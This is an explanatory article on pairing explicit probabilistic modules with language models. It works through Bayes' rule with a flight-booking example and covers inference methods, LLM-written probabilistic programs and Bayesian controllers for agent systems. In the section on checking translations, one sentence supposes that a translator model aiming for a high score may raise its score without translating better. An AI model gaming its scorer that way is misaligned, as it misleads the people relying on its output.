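# Explicit probabilistic reasoning modules paired with language models for long-horizon inference

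## Beliefs, evidence and language models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. An explicit probabilistic module is separate software that stores a probability for each of several named hypotheses and updates those probabilities by a stated rule whenever it receives evidence. The language model converts text into evidence for the module. Researchers pair the two for tasks in which evidence arrives gradually, over a long conversation or many steps of work, and the conclusion depends on all of it together.

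The question of whether a reasoning system needs an explicit probabilistic module is a newer form of an old dispute. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), by van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, divides the study of machine reasoning into two camps. One regards random variables and probability calculations as more or less an engineering requirement. The other, deep learning, relies on optimisation instead. Language models are products of the second camp. Explaining what the first camp thinks they lack requires a little probability theory, and a single example can illustrate nearly all of it.

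### One user, two hypotheses

A flight-booking assistant serves a user who cares mainly about either price or speed. The assistant can observe only which flights the user picks, so the user's preference is a latent variable, a quantity that has to be inferred because it cannot be observed. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) built an experiment on this situation, with simulated users who choose among three flights in each of five rounds. The simplified version here has two kinds of user and two flights.

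Before the first choice, the assistant gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, called the prior. It also needs assumptions about how each kind of user behaves. Suppose a price-minded user picks the cheap flight with probability 0.8, and a speed-minded user picks it with probability 0.3 (the cheap flight sometimes leaves at the right hour). These numbers are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. They need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different kind of user.

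Now the user picks the cheap flight. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis, the posterior:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for "price-minded" and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "speed-minded". Their sum, 0.55, is P(evidence), the prior probability of a cheap choice. The posterior for "price-minded" is therefore 0.40 / 0.55, or 0.727.

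This posterior becomes the prior for the next round. A second cheap choice raises the estimated probability that the user is price-minded to 0.877. The user then pays extra for the fast flight, which a price-minded user does with probability 0.2 and a speed-minded one with probability 0.7. The estimate drops to 0.670, which is lower than after a single cheap choice, so the fast choice more than cancelled out one of the cheap ones.

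Each cheap choice multiplies the odds on "price-minded" by 0.8/0.3, about 2.67, while a fast choice multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or divides them by 3.5. Because every update is a multiplication, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probability. If the fast choice comes first, the probability is 0.222, then 0.432, then 0.670, the same final value as before. This assumes that the preference doesn't change and that each choice depends only on the preference, not on earlier choices. If the user's priorities shift halfway through, recent choices deserve more weight and the order matters again.

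### Keeping the belief and dropping the history

The probabilities 0.670 and 0.330 are the assistant's belief state, its current probability distribution over the latent variable. The assistant can predict the next choice just as well from this belief state without a record of the first three choices. The probability of another cheap pick is 0.670 × 0.8 + 0.330 × 0.3, or about 0.635, regardless of the order of those three choices.

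This holds beyond flights. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) calls the belief state a "sufficient statistic" for the past, meaning that once an agent has computed it properly, further details of its history add no information about the present state of the world. The online tutorial *A Simpler Model* credits the result to Åström and Striebel in 1965. The 1998 paper's example is a robot that navigates with unreliable movements and unreliable sensors. In a small version, the robot is in a row of four squares, the third of which is the goal, and the other three look identical. Its belief starts at one third for each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. The belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45. After it tries again and still does not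 see the goal, the belief is 0.10, 0.164, 0, 0.736, so the robot is probably in the rightmost square.

The robot's update has one more step than the assistant's because the latent variable, the robot's position, changes. The robot first works out where its action may have taken it from each possible square, then weights those places by how well they fit what it observed.

Kaelbling and colleagues consider storing only the best guess and reject it, because an agent has to take account of how unsure it is. A lost robot, for example, should perhaps look for a landmark. Likewise, an assistant that gives a probability of 0.670 to the user being "price-minded" has a good reason to ask a question, and one that gives 0.99 has much less. A system that stored only the label "price-minded" would treat the two cases alike.

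The belief state is sufficient, however, only for the hypotheses the designer wrote down. If the user cares about legroom but the hypotheses leave it out, no number in the belief state represents that preference, and the assistant cannot go back and check the record once it has deleted it. A missing hypothesis is one form of misspecification, a fault in the probability model itself.

### The example as a program

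Two hypotheses are few enough to work through by hand. For more complex problems, researchers often write the probability model as a probabilistic program, which is ordinary code with two extra commands, one to draw a random value and one to condition on an observation. Here is the flight example written as a probabilistic program.

```
price_minded = sample(Bernoulli(0.5))
p_cheap = 0.8 if price_minded else 0.3
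observe(Bernoulli(p_cheap), 1)    # cheap
observe(Bernoulli(p_cheap), 1)    # cheap
observe(Bernoulli(p_cheap), 0)    # fast
return price_minded
```

Bernoulli(p) gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The `sample` line is the prior. Each `observe` line fixes the outcome of one choice and weights the run by how probable that outcome was. The program's meaning is the distribution over the values it returns, rather than any single run. Here that distribution is 0.670 for "true" and 0.330 for "false".

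*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) gives an even smaller example, a program that tosses two fair coins and uses an `observe` statement to require at least one head. The statement blocks every run with two tails, so the three remaining outcomes each have probability 1/3.

The same two commands can also handle more complex problems. Van de Meent and colleagues describe a program that generates Captchas, the distorted strings that websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning the program on a particular image yields a distribution over the strings that might have produced it. For one smudged Captcha, the posterior is divided between "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY", which is right because nobody could tell whether the fourth character was a B or an R. The designer wrote code that turns text into a picture, and inference used that code to work back from the picture to the text.

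The program describes a problem, which is then solved by an inference engine, the algorithm that computes or approximates the posterior. *Coarse-to-Fine Sequential Monte Carlo for Probabilistic Programs* (2015) treats this separation of modelling assumptions from inference technique as a distinguishing feature of probabilistic programming. Because of it, one can change the assumptions about users without rewriting the inference engine.

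### Computing a posterior

The crudest inference method is rejection sampling. Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, applies it to an election poll that splits 51 to 49. The program draws a true vote share at random, simulates a poll of 100 voters, repeats this millions of times, and discards every run that fails to reproduce the real poll. In 58 per cent of the remaining runs, the candidate who led the poll wins the election. The drawback is that most runs are discarded. In the flight example, about one run in ten reproduces the sequence cheap, cheap, fast. For a particular sequence of sixteen cheap and four fast choices, it is about one run in 44,000. A long record of evidence therefore makes the method impractical, even though more evidence ought to make inference easier, and three other methods are used for most serious inference.

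Enumeration lists every possible setting of the latent variables, computes prior times likelihood for each, and divides each product by the total. The arithmetic above was enumeration over two settings. Enumeration is exact, and Qiu and colleagues could use it because they simulated only 624 kinds of user. (Four flight features with five possible attitudes to each make 625 kinds; the one left out is presumably the user with no preferences.) But the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of random choices in the program. Ten yes-or-no preferences give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give over a billion. The textbook chapter *Prologue* notes that enumeration also fails on continuous quantities, which have uncountably many values.

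Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids listing every hypothesis by moving among them so that the time it spends on each is proportional to its posterior probability. The most common method, Metropolis–Hastings, proposes a jump from the current hypothesis to another and accepts it with probability min(1, r), where r is the new hypothesis's prior times likelihood divided by the old one's. (The general formula also corrects for proposals that favour one direction.) After the observations cheap, cheap, fast, those products are 0.064 for "price-minded" and 0.0315 for "speed-minded". The chain therefore always accepts a proposed jump to "price-minded" and accepts a proposed jump away from it 49 per cent of the time. Over a long run, it spends 67 per cent of its steps at "price-minded".

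P(evidence) never enters the calculation, because it cancels in the ratio. This is useful because P(evidence) is a sum over every possible setting and is usually the part that nobody can compute. The drawback is that successive samples resemble one another, and a chain can get stuck. In an example from *Prologue*, ten random numbers have to sum to almost exactly 5, and the chain accepts only 1 to 2 per cent of its proposals.

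Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, suits evidence that arrives bit by bit. It keeps a set of weighted guesses, called particles. In an example with 1,000 particles, 500 start as "price-minded" and 500 as "speed-minded", one group for each kind of user. When the first cheap choice arrives, each price-minded particle gets weight 0.8 and each speed-minded one 0.3. The algorithm then resamples, drawing 1,000 new particles from the old ones in proportion to weight, so better guesses tend to be copied and worse ones dropped. On average, 727 particles are now price-minded. That number rises to about 877 after the second cheap choice and falls to about 670 after the fast one. The algorithm never goes back over earlier evidence, whereas a basic Markov chain has to start again on a new target each time evidence arrives.

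A particle filter can lose a hypothesis when all the particles that represent it die out. With ten particles instead of 1,000, about one run in three has no "speed-minded" particle left after the two cheap choices. From then on the filter gives "price-minded" a probability of 1, however many fast choices follow. Adding particles fixes this in small problems, but often not in problems with many latent variables. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that such methods often perform poorly in high dimensions and that resampling cannot fully repair them.

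### Letting a network produce the answer

When someone pastes the user's three choices into a chatbot and asks which flight comes next, the reply depends on those choices even though none of these algorithms runs. The language model adjusts to evidence in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If anything in the network corresponds to 0.670, it is somewhere in the network's internal activity, not in a labelled variable that an engineer could read.

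Amortised inference is a different idea, though the two can coincide. It trains a network to output an approximate posterior directly, which avoids computing one step by step at run time. In the flight example, each training step draws a type of user from the prior, simulates a few choices, and has the network output a probability that the user is price-minded. It then adjusts the weights to reward probability placed on the truth. Training repeats this for a million simulated users. About 67 per cent of the users who chose cheap, cheap, fast will be price-minded, so the answer that scores best on that sequence is 0.670. The network can learn to give this answer even though its code doesn't contain Bayes' rule. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) describes amortising as storing earlier computation and reusing it on similar new problems. On a sequence unlike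 anything in training, the network will still output a number, but there is no guarantee that it will be near the posterior.

Ordinary training could in principle teach a language model to perform amortised inference of this sort in context. One of the main disputes is whether it does.

### Two ways for probabilities to be good

A system's probabilities are coherent if together they obey the rules of probability. They are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 70 per cent of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 70 per cent turn out to be true. A system can have either property without the other.

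The assistant can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose it applies Bayes' rule correctly with its prior of 0.5, but works for an airline where only one customer in five is price-minded. After a customer makes one cheap choice, the assistant gives a probability of 0.727 that the customer is price-minded, but only 40 per cent of the airline's customers who have made one such choice are price-minded.

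An assistant can be calibrated without being coherent. If an airline's customers split evenly between price-minded users and others, an assistant that always answers 0.5 is calibrated, because half the users to whom it gives 0.5 are price-minded. But if it also puts the likelihood of a cheap choice at 0.8 for price-minded users and 0.3 for the others, Bayes' rule requires it to move to 0.727 after a cheap choice, so staying at 0.5 is incoherent. Its answers are also useless, which calibration alone does not rule out. A practical advantage of coherence is that researchers can check it without knowing the truth about any user. The martingale test, for example, checks that the possible posteriors average out to the prior.

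### Where the updating should happen

A probabilistic reasoning module is explicit if it sits outside the language model, has named hypotheses, and updates their probabilities by a stated rule. A chatbot that writes "I am 73 per cent sure" does not meet this definition, because no stated rule connects that number with the one it wrote five minutes earlier. The source of the likelihoods matters less to the definition. They may be a language model's guesses, and the guesses may be poor, but anyone can read them and redo the calculation.

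The nesting can also go the other way, with the language model inside the probabilistic program. Staton shows programs whose `sample` and `observe` commands draw on a language model's next-word probabilities, for instance to continue the phrase "The Fed says" in words of at most five letters. These programs use the same machinery to infer the wording of a sentence rather than a fact about a user or the world.

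Inference is long-horizon when the evidence arrives over many steps and early errors can carry forward. Suppose the first of three choices was fast but the assistant recorded it as cheap. After two more cheap choices, the assistant's probability should be 0.670 but is 0.950. The odds are 9.3 times too high, and they stay that way however many later choices the assistant reads correctly. Small errors that recur are worse. If each step overstates the likelihood ratio by 10%, the odds are wrong by a factor of about 117 after fifty steps. Exact arithmetic prevents errors in combining the evidence, but it can't prevent either of these mistakes, because both come from how the system reads the evidence.

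Researchers have taken four positions on which part of the system should combine the evidence. Wong and colleagues have the language model translate sentences into a probabilistic program, and an inference engine does the reasoning. Others leave the language model unchanged and control it with an external Bayesian component that keeps the belief state and chooses the next step. A third group expects the language model to do the inference itself from the evidence in its context. A fourth group trains a network until its outputs approximate the posterior. Qiu and colleagues, for example, fine-tune language models to imitate an assistant that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

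## The language model translates and a probabilistic program reasons

In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that reasoning should take place in a world model, a probabilistic program that represents how a situation works and what is uncertain about it. Language should carry information into and out of that program. He thinks the AI industry has this relation backwards, because companies treat a language model as the thinker and give it tools, such as calculators and code, to make it more rational.

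Tenenbaum has developed this position with Lionel Wong, Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka and others. They believe that human minds work roughly this way, and they often test a program by how closely its answers match people's. Such a program could be useful even if minds work differently, so the claim about usefulness and the claim about minds need separate evidence.

### The case against scaling alone

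Tenenbaum thinks the scaling thesis reverses the order in which intelligence develops in nature. The thesis holds that a system that learns to predict patterns in enough data will acquire world models, reasoning and social understanding. A mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a human's and no text to learn from, yet it quickly works out how to move and handle objects in unfamiliar places. Human infants reason about the world before they can speak. Brain imaging also supports this view, because the networks that process language are distinct from those that do other kinds of thinking.

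Tenenbaum also points to the uneven performance of language models. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored among the top 0.1 per cent of American students on the AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 answered every AIME question correctly but got less than 75 per cent of the questions right in a contest for third and fourth graders. Both models have successors, so these scores are weak evidence about what current systems can do.

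Tenenbaum's other comparison involves stacks of blocks. In a 2025 study he cites, language models with vision could name the colours of the blocks in a picture but did not match people's judgments about whether the stack would fall. An older Bayesian model matches those judgments closely. It reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and simulates what happens next in an approximate physics engine. Tenenbaum and three colleagues later replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks", and had a language model turn each description into simulation code. The predictions, averaged over a few translations and a few simulations, fitted people's judgments almost as well as with pictures.

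These results show that building world models first is one route to intelligence, but they don't rule out reaching it through text prediction. Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars". The block comparison also gives the Bayesian approach a slight advantage, because researchers supplied its physics engine. Tenenbaum acknowledges that cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code in every domain where such models predict people well.

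### From a sentence to a probability

Wong and colleagues (2023) call their proposal rational meaning construction. It treats the meaning of a sentence as code in a probabilistic program. In their system, Codex, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned on source code, translates sentences into this code, and the probabilistic programming language Church performs the inference.

A researcher first writes a background program, which describes how a kind of situation works and contains no facts about any particular case. The paper's main example is a tug-of-war tournament. The program draws each player's strength from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. Each player also has a laziness between 0 and 1, which sets how likely they are to slack off in a given match. The program uses these values to calculate each team's strength.

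Codex then receives the background program, a handful of example translations and a new sentence, and it continues the pattern with a line of Church. A sentence can become a definition, which adds a concept such as "the faculty team"; a condition, which records an observation, as `observe` did in the flight program; or a query, which encodes a question. The user marks which sentences are observations and which are questions.

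In the story, Josh beats Lio, then beats Alex, and then beats the two of them as a team. A listener might wonder how a newcomer, Gabe, would do against him. In simplified form, the translation is:

```
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(alex)))
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
(query     (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))
```

The story describes each result in different words, such as "claim victory" and "could not beat", and Codex maps them all to the same function. The translation loses some of the meaning. For example, "Even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the code doesn't record that.

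Church now runs rejection sampling until it has 1,000 simulated tournaments that fit the three conditions. In these tournaments, Josh's average strength is a little under 70, and Gabe beats him in 23.90 per cent of them. Before any matches, the figure would have been 50 per cent, because the background program treats all players alike.

Gabe then wins in an upset. Either Gabe is strong or Josh was not trying. If the user adds that Josh tends to slack off, Codex writes a condition that sets a threshold for his laziness, and the estimate of Gabe's strength falls. If Josh is rarely lazy, the estimate rises. Josh's laziness changes the estimate of Gabe's strength because both affect who wins, without anyone having written a rule that connects them.

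Tug-of-war is the paper's example of probabilistic reasoning, the first of its four domains. The second is relational reasoning about families, where some conclusions are certain and others are not. If Charlie has two known children, Avery and Blake, and a grandchild named Dana, either child could be Dana's parent. Given the further information that Blake has two children and Dana is an only child, the program rules Blake out. The other two domains are perceptual and physical reasoning about scenes of objects, and social reasoning about agents with goals and plans.

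Wong and colleagues chose these examples for their simplicity and describe the paper as prospective. It shows that a language model and a probabilistic program can work together, but not how often the translation goes wrong on sentences they did not select, or how much work it would take to write a background program for every topic that might come up.

### A new program for each situation

A probabilistic program for tug-of-war has no variable for a stomach virus or an energy drink. People easily take such details into account, and *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they do so by building a small mental model for each situation. The paper's system uses a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to write a new program for each problem.

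The language model first translates the observations and questions into code that calls functions not yet defined, such as one for an athlete's effort in a race. It then writes down relevant background knowledge in plain English, for example that stronger athletes probably tend to put in extra effort, and lists which variables depend on which. From this it writes a program that defines all the missing functions. The system then answers the questions by rejection sampling. In the early stages, the language model also scores several candidates, and the system keeps only the best. At the program stage, the system accepts the first candidate that runs and returns an answer.

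When a commentator mentioned that a competitor had taken an energy drink, one of these programs multiplied the competitor's pulling strength by 1.3. The language model supplied that number, which no one had measured.

The researchers tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Seventy-eight people read versions that spelled out how strength and effort affect results, and 80 read versions that left this to common knowledge. For a third experiment, one group of 20 people made up new details, such as injuries, and another group of 20 judged the stories with those details added. Each story came with eight related questions, and participants gave five guesses per question to show how uncertain they were.

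The synthesised programs generally agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. Llama alone, whether it answered directly or reasoned in words first, was usually further from human judgment. The gap was widest with the made-up details and almost absent in biathlon. A tentative look at the answers suggested that Llama gave upsets too much weight, with a single loss by a fast runner often cancelling or reversing its estimate of who was faster.

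The experiment measured only how closely answers resembled people's, not whether they were right. Its baseline, Llama-3.1, is also old by now. Wong and colleagues expected reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, to do better on the questions and to write better programs, but left open which effect would be larger.

By this stage the language model translates and also decides which factors matter, how they depend on one another and how large their effects are. Tenenbaum argues that a small, cheap language model will be enough because it only has to understand language. That argument fits the 2023 system better than this one. The probabilistic program still keeps the answers about Sam's strength, effort and next race consistent with one another, given the assumptions in the code.

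### Averaging over many programs

A language model that writes a poor program on one attempt may write a good one on the next. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, exploits this variation. The user describes a problem in plain language and supplies the data as numbers. The language model writes many candidate programs in Stan, a widely used probabilistic programming language, and the method combines their answers. If t is the user's text, x the data, m a program and z the quantity of interest, then:

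p(z | x, t) = Σₘ p(m | x, t) × p(z | x, m), where p(m | x, t) ∝ p(m | t) × p(x | m)

This is Bayes' rule with whole programs as the hypotheses. The prior, p(m | t), is the probability that the language model writes program m in response to the text. The marginal likelihood, p(x | m), is the probability that the program assigns to the data after averaging over its unknown quantities. It is the same P(evidence) that cancelled out of the Markov chain calculation, where there was only one program. With several programs, it can differ between them, and a higher value raises a program's posterior probability.

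Nobody can sum over every possible program, and companies often do not reveal p(m | t). Domke therefore samples N programs and gives the nth one the weight

wₙ = p(x | mₙ) / Σₖ p(x | mₖ)

The prior has disappeared from the weight because programs with a high prior turn up more often in the sample.

In one of Domke's test problems, a user has noted whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants to know whether it will rain tomorrow. It rained on only eight of the days, which suggests a low probability, but wet days came in runs and the last three days were wet, which suggests a higher one. The language model wrote 1,024 programs, of which 960 worked. A plain average of their answers puts the probability of rain at 0.573, and the weighted average puts it at 0.793.

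Two simple programs are enough to reproduce the effect. The first treats the days as independent, with an unknown rain rate equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It gives the exact 22-day record a probability of about 1 in 7.4 million and puts tomorrow's chance of rain at 0.375. The second picks the first day's weather by a coin toss, and each later day repeats the previous day's weather with some unknown probability. It gives the record a probability of about 1 in 263,000 and puts tomorrow's chance of rain at 0.783. (The weather repeats in 17 of the 21 pairs of neighbouring days; the paper gives 14, which does not match its printed data.) The second program makes the record 28 times more probable, so it gets 97 per cent of the weight. The weighted average chance of rain tomorrow is 0.769, compared with 0.579 for the unweighted average.

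The weighting helped less in other problems. When estimating a politician's popularity over a year of polls, one program received essentially all the weight, and the result had little obvious advantage over the plain average. The weighted answer was also not obviously better in a problem about city temperatures. When one program receives all the weight, sampling a thousand programs amounts to choosing one, and the final answer no longer reflects doubt about which program is right.

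### Testing programs by experiment

Two programs can explain the available data equally well and still predict different results for an intervention. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) adds a way to choose the next experiment. The agent keeps a pool of causal models, each with a weight proportional to its prior times its marginal likelihood. It looks for the experiment on which the models' predictions differ most, runs it and updates the weights. The language model's only role is to propose new models or changes to old ones when the best model still predicts badly.

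A chemistry example shows how disagreement between laws guides the choice of measurement. A reaction's speed might be proportional to the concentration C of an ingredient, or it might level off as C / (K + C), the Michaelis–Menten law for enzymes. If K is 1, the two laws differ by only 3 per cent at a concentration of 0.03, so a measurement there is nearly useless for telling them apart. At a concentration of 3, they differ by a factor of four.

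Murphy's chemistry benchmark has 57 simulated reactions, each with seven inputs the agent can control. The agent starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more. The agent weights each candidate model by exp(−BIC/2), where BIC is a standard approximation that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. With 15 measurements, an added parameter has to raise the likelihood by a factor of more than about 3.9 to increase the model's weight. The main competing method, LLM-AutoSciLab, combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas.

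Murphy's agent reached lower error with fewer measurements overall. This comparison covers only the 115 of 171 attempted runs in which the rival produced a result that Murphy could evaluate at every budget. Results varied by reaction. After 15 measurements, both systems passed (error below 0.05) on the plain Michaelis–Menten law. On a compound law with an inhibitor and a temperature effect, the agent's error was 0.033 and the rival's was 0.750; the rival's formula raised temperature to the power of 25.8. On fractal kinetics, the agent settled on the wrong formula, with an error of 0.115, while the rival passed with 0.018. The agent's starting pool contained nine textbook mechanisms, which may have given it an advantage on a benchmark of nine such mechanisms and 48 compound laws.

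The second benchmark simulates blood sugar in 30 virtual diabetes patients. For each patient, the agent sees two episodes of meals and insulin, chooses four more, and then predicts the effect of twelve new combinations. The third simulates single neurons whose ion channels open and close partly at random. In this benchmark, Murphy held the proposed models and the data fixed and changed only the inference. Good proposals from the language model were evidently not enough for accurate predictions. For one neuron, a version that represented the randomness and used particle methods had an error of 0.38 over 24 test questions, while a version that ignored the randomness and used BIC had an error of 7.41.

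Murphy also gave the agent's data to the same language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and asked it to predict the outcomes itself. It did worse than the agent on all three benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with Llama, since the language model is recent and the test measures accuracy rather than resemblance to people. It still does not isolate the value of explicit probabilities, because the agent had numerical fitting and simulation that the language model lacked, and Murphy states that the comparison did not control for computing power.

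### Valid programs with the wrong meaning

An inference engine computes the posterior of whatever program it receives. If the language model translates the problem incorrectly, the engine will return a precise answer to a different problem. Critics therefore consider translation the least reliable step in these systems, and the systems' designers have found many translation errors.

When Wong and colleagues read the programs from the 2025 study, they found some that contradicted the English description the language model had just written. In one description, a canoe's speed depended on the average speed of its rowers, but the code sometimes failed to take an average. If the code added the speeds instead, two canoes with two rowers each would still finish in the same order, so that race wouldn't reveal the error. But two rowers with speeds of 40 would beat a single rower with a speed of 60,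 when they should lose under the description.

Errors about time did more damage. A commentator might mention that a player pulled a muscle in one match and was weaker from then on, but the programs often failed to restrict the effect to later matches. One program represented such an injury by multiplying strength by 0.7. If a program wrongly applies that factor to an earlier match, a player who beat an opponent pulling at 50 must have had a strength above 71 rather than above 50. Correct inference on that program would then rate an ordinary player as exceptional.

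Other phrases have no single correct translation. Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, which covers 31 per cent of players in the tug-of-war program. A threshold of 70 would cover 16 per cent and fit the words about as well. Readers see the final probability to two decimal places but can't tell from it that Codex chose between plausible thresholds.

Domke's figures show how often a language model's programs run at all:

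| Problem | Programs written | Compiled and allowed inference |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of a coin (three descriptions) | 1,024 each | 82.8–96.6% |
| Rain | 1,024 | 93.8% |
| City temperatures | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Opinion polls | 1,024 | 55.5% |
| Gold in a rod, 30 tests | 16,384 | 1.2% |
| Gold in a rod, 150 tests | 16,384 | 0.4% |

These figures come from Llama-3.3-70B, and newer models may well do better. In the gold problem, the user had also "forgotten" to give the types of some of the data. But the table measures only validity, which is the easy part because a compiler catches invalid programs automatically. The canoe and injury programs would have counted as successes despite their errors. Wong and colleagues found those errors by reading the code, and they say such errors happen "sometimes" or "often" rather than giving a rate.

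One reply to the objection is to have the language model write many programs, say a thousand, and weight them by marginal likelihood, which should push the bad ones down. This weighting gives some protection when the data are numbers that every program shares, as in Domke's problems. It can do harm when the language model also translates the evidence. In the tug-of-war story, Gabe had a 23.9 per cent chance of beating Josh and then beat him. Suppose half of the sampled translations record this result correctly and half reverse it. The correct translations give the result they record a probability of 0.239, and the reversed ones give theirs 0.761. Weighting by marginal likelihood then favours the reversed translations by about 3.2 to 1, because Josh was more likely to win.

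Even with shared data, the weights depend on details that should not matter. Two programs that describe the same model in different coordinates have the same marginal likelihood, but Domke's method replaces it with a lower bound, and *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) points out that this bound can differ between the two. A model's weight then depends partly on how the language model happened to write the program. Domke mentions a similar fault in Stan. If a program uses a constraint to restrict a bell curve centered at zero to positive values, Stan doesn't rescale the curve, so the marginal likelihood is half what it should be. Five such constraints would make it 32 times too small. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) objects that Domke's weights assume at least one sampled program is adequate, and proposes weights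 based on predictive performance instead.

Checking a translation against something outside the program can catch more errors than weighting does. Murphy's agent compares its best model with the result of a new experiment, so a bad prediction will usually reveal a model that has the wrong meaning. A system that reads a story once and answers a question about it has no new result to check against. It can ask a language model to score the translation, as the 2025 system does in its early stages, but that model may miss the same errors as the translator, and a translator that aims for a high score may learn to raise its score without translating better. A person can also read the code. In *AutoStan*, a discussion on the Stan users' forum, one participant warned that coding agents "do make silly things, too", and another replied that with Stan one can at least understand what the agent is doing.

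A related approach checks a text while the language model is still writing it. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025), one language model writes a program that controls how another generates text. The inference engine keeps several unfinished candidates, scores them at each step and shifts computation to the better ones. For example, when the program forces the word "Glasgow" after "The year begins", that candidate's score drops sharply and the engine discards it. This method catches text that breaks a rule in the program or that the generating model finds improbable. Because a fluent mistranslation breaks no rule and looks probable, the method would miss it.

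Fixes have worked best when researchers could see what was missing. The programs in the 2025 study handled injuries properly once Wong and colleagues gave the system a small library of code for "before", "during" and "after". The system could use these concepts in new stories but had trouble inventing them, and its programs stayed close to the examples in its prompt.

On a long task, an error in the background program does more harm than a single mistranslated observation, because it recurs at every step and compounds like the small repeated errors in the flight example. But it is also easier to undo, because whoever finds the faulty line of code can correct it and rerun the inference on all the past observations, if the system has stored them.

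## A Bayesian controller around an unchanged language model

Wong and colleagues use probability to model the situation that a text describes. A system working through a long task also has to decide which tool to run, whether to ask the user something first, and when to stop and hand over a result. In *Position* (2026), Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues argue that the controller, the part of the system that makes these decisions, should use Bayes' rule, and that the language model can stay as it is. The controller keeps a belief state over a few quantities that matter to the task, treats every message from a language model or a tool as evidence about them, and takes the step with the highest expected net benefit.

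### Probabilities of words and probabilities of success

The controller has to compute its own probabilities because a language model's probabilities are about tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up a text. Asked for the capital of France, a model may give similar probabilities to opening with "Paris" and opening with "The capital", though both openings lead to the same answer. While writing a function, it may give almost every next token a probability close to 1 even though the finished function has an even chance of failing its tests. The controller needs that chance of failure, which token probabilities don't supply. Papamarkou and colleagues add that language models do not reliably update as Bayes' rule requires (some fail the martingale test, for instance).

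One could try to make the language model itself Bayesian by replacing its single setting of weights with a probability distribution and averaging its predictions over that distribution. Papamarkou and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding at present. Their argument for a Bayesian controller would hold even if this approach worked, because the system would still have to decide whether one more check is worth doing.

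Their main example is a coding assistant made of several agents, each a language model or program with its own job. One writes a function, another retrieves similar code, a third scans for security faults and a fourth runs the tests. The latent variable Y is 1 if the function passes every test and 0 if it fails any. When agent i sends message z, the controller updates its belief:

new P(Y) ∝ old P(Y) × P(z | Y)^αᵢ

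The exponent αᵢ is a reliability weight. Setting it to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Values below 1 weaken the evidence, and this down-weighting is also one of the proposed remedies for agents that share the same errors.

Suppose 60 per cent of first drafts pass their tests. The security scanner reports no faults in one draft, as it does for 90 per cent of code that passes and 40 per cent of code that fails. Giving this report full weight raises the draft's probability of passing from 0.6 to 0.771. Giving it a weight of 0.5 raises the probability only to 0.692.

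The 90 and 40 per cent figures would come from records of past tasks that pair each message with the test result. A real message may be a page of prose, so Papamarkou and colleagues suggest training a small model to estimate from each message the probability that the code will pass, and checking those estimates on tasks held back from training. Interpreting messages then becomes a statistical problem with a measurable answer, as long as the system eventually records whether the code worked.

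The same scheme applies to other decisions, such as diagnosing a computer system failure. The hypotheses might be a memory leak, a timing fault and a change in an outside service. Agents that read logs or recent code changes supply the evidence, and the controller calls in a human engineer if no cause becomes probable enough. Across many tasks, the controller can also learn which agent tends to succeed at which kind of request.

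### What a question is worth

A probability of 0.771 does not settle whether to run another check. That depends on what the check costs and on whether its result could change the decision. Decision theorists have had a measure for this, the value of information, since the 1960s:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

In the flight example, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.727 to the user being price-minded after seeing one cheap choice. If it has to book now, it should book the cheap flight, and it will be right 72.7 per cent of the time. It could instead ask whether price or speed matters more. Suppose users answer correctly nine times in ten. If the answer is "price", the probability rises to 0.960. If the answer is "speed", it falls to 0.229 and the assistant should book the fast flight. In both cases the assistant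 follows the answer, so it will be right 90 per cent of the time.

The question therefore raises the chance of a correct booking by 0.173. If a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the assistant should ask only if the penalty for interrupting the user is less than 0.173. If a correct booking is worth 10, the limit is 1.73.

Now suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.95 that the user is price-minded. Asking the same question then has no value, because even if the user answers "speed", the probability falls only to 0.679 and the assistant still books the cheap flight.

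Many systems rank questions by a simpler measure, expected information gain, which is the average fall in uncertainty from an answer, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The flight question has an expected gain of 0.433 bits at a belief of 0.727 and 0.115 bits at 0.95. A question can therefore score above zero even when its answer cannot affect the booking.

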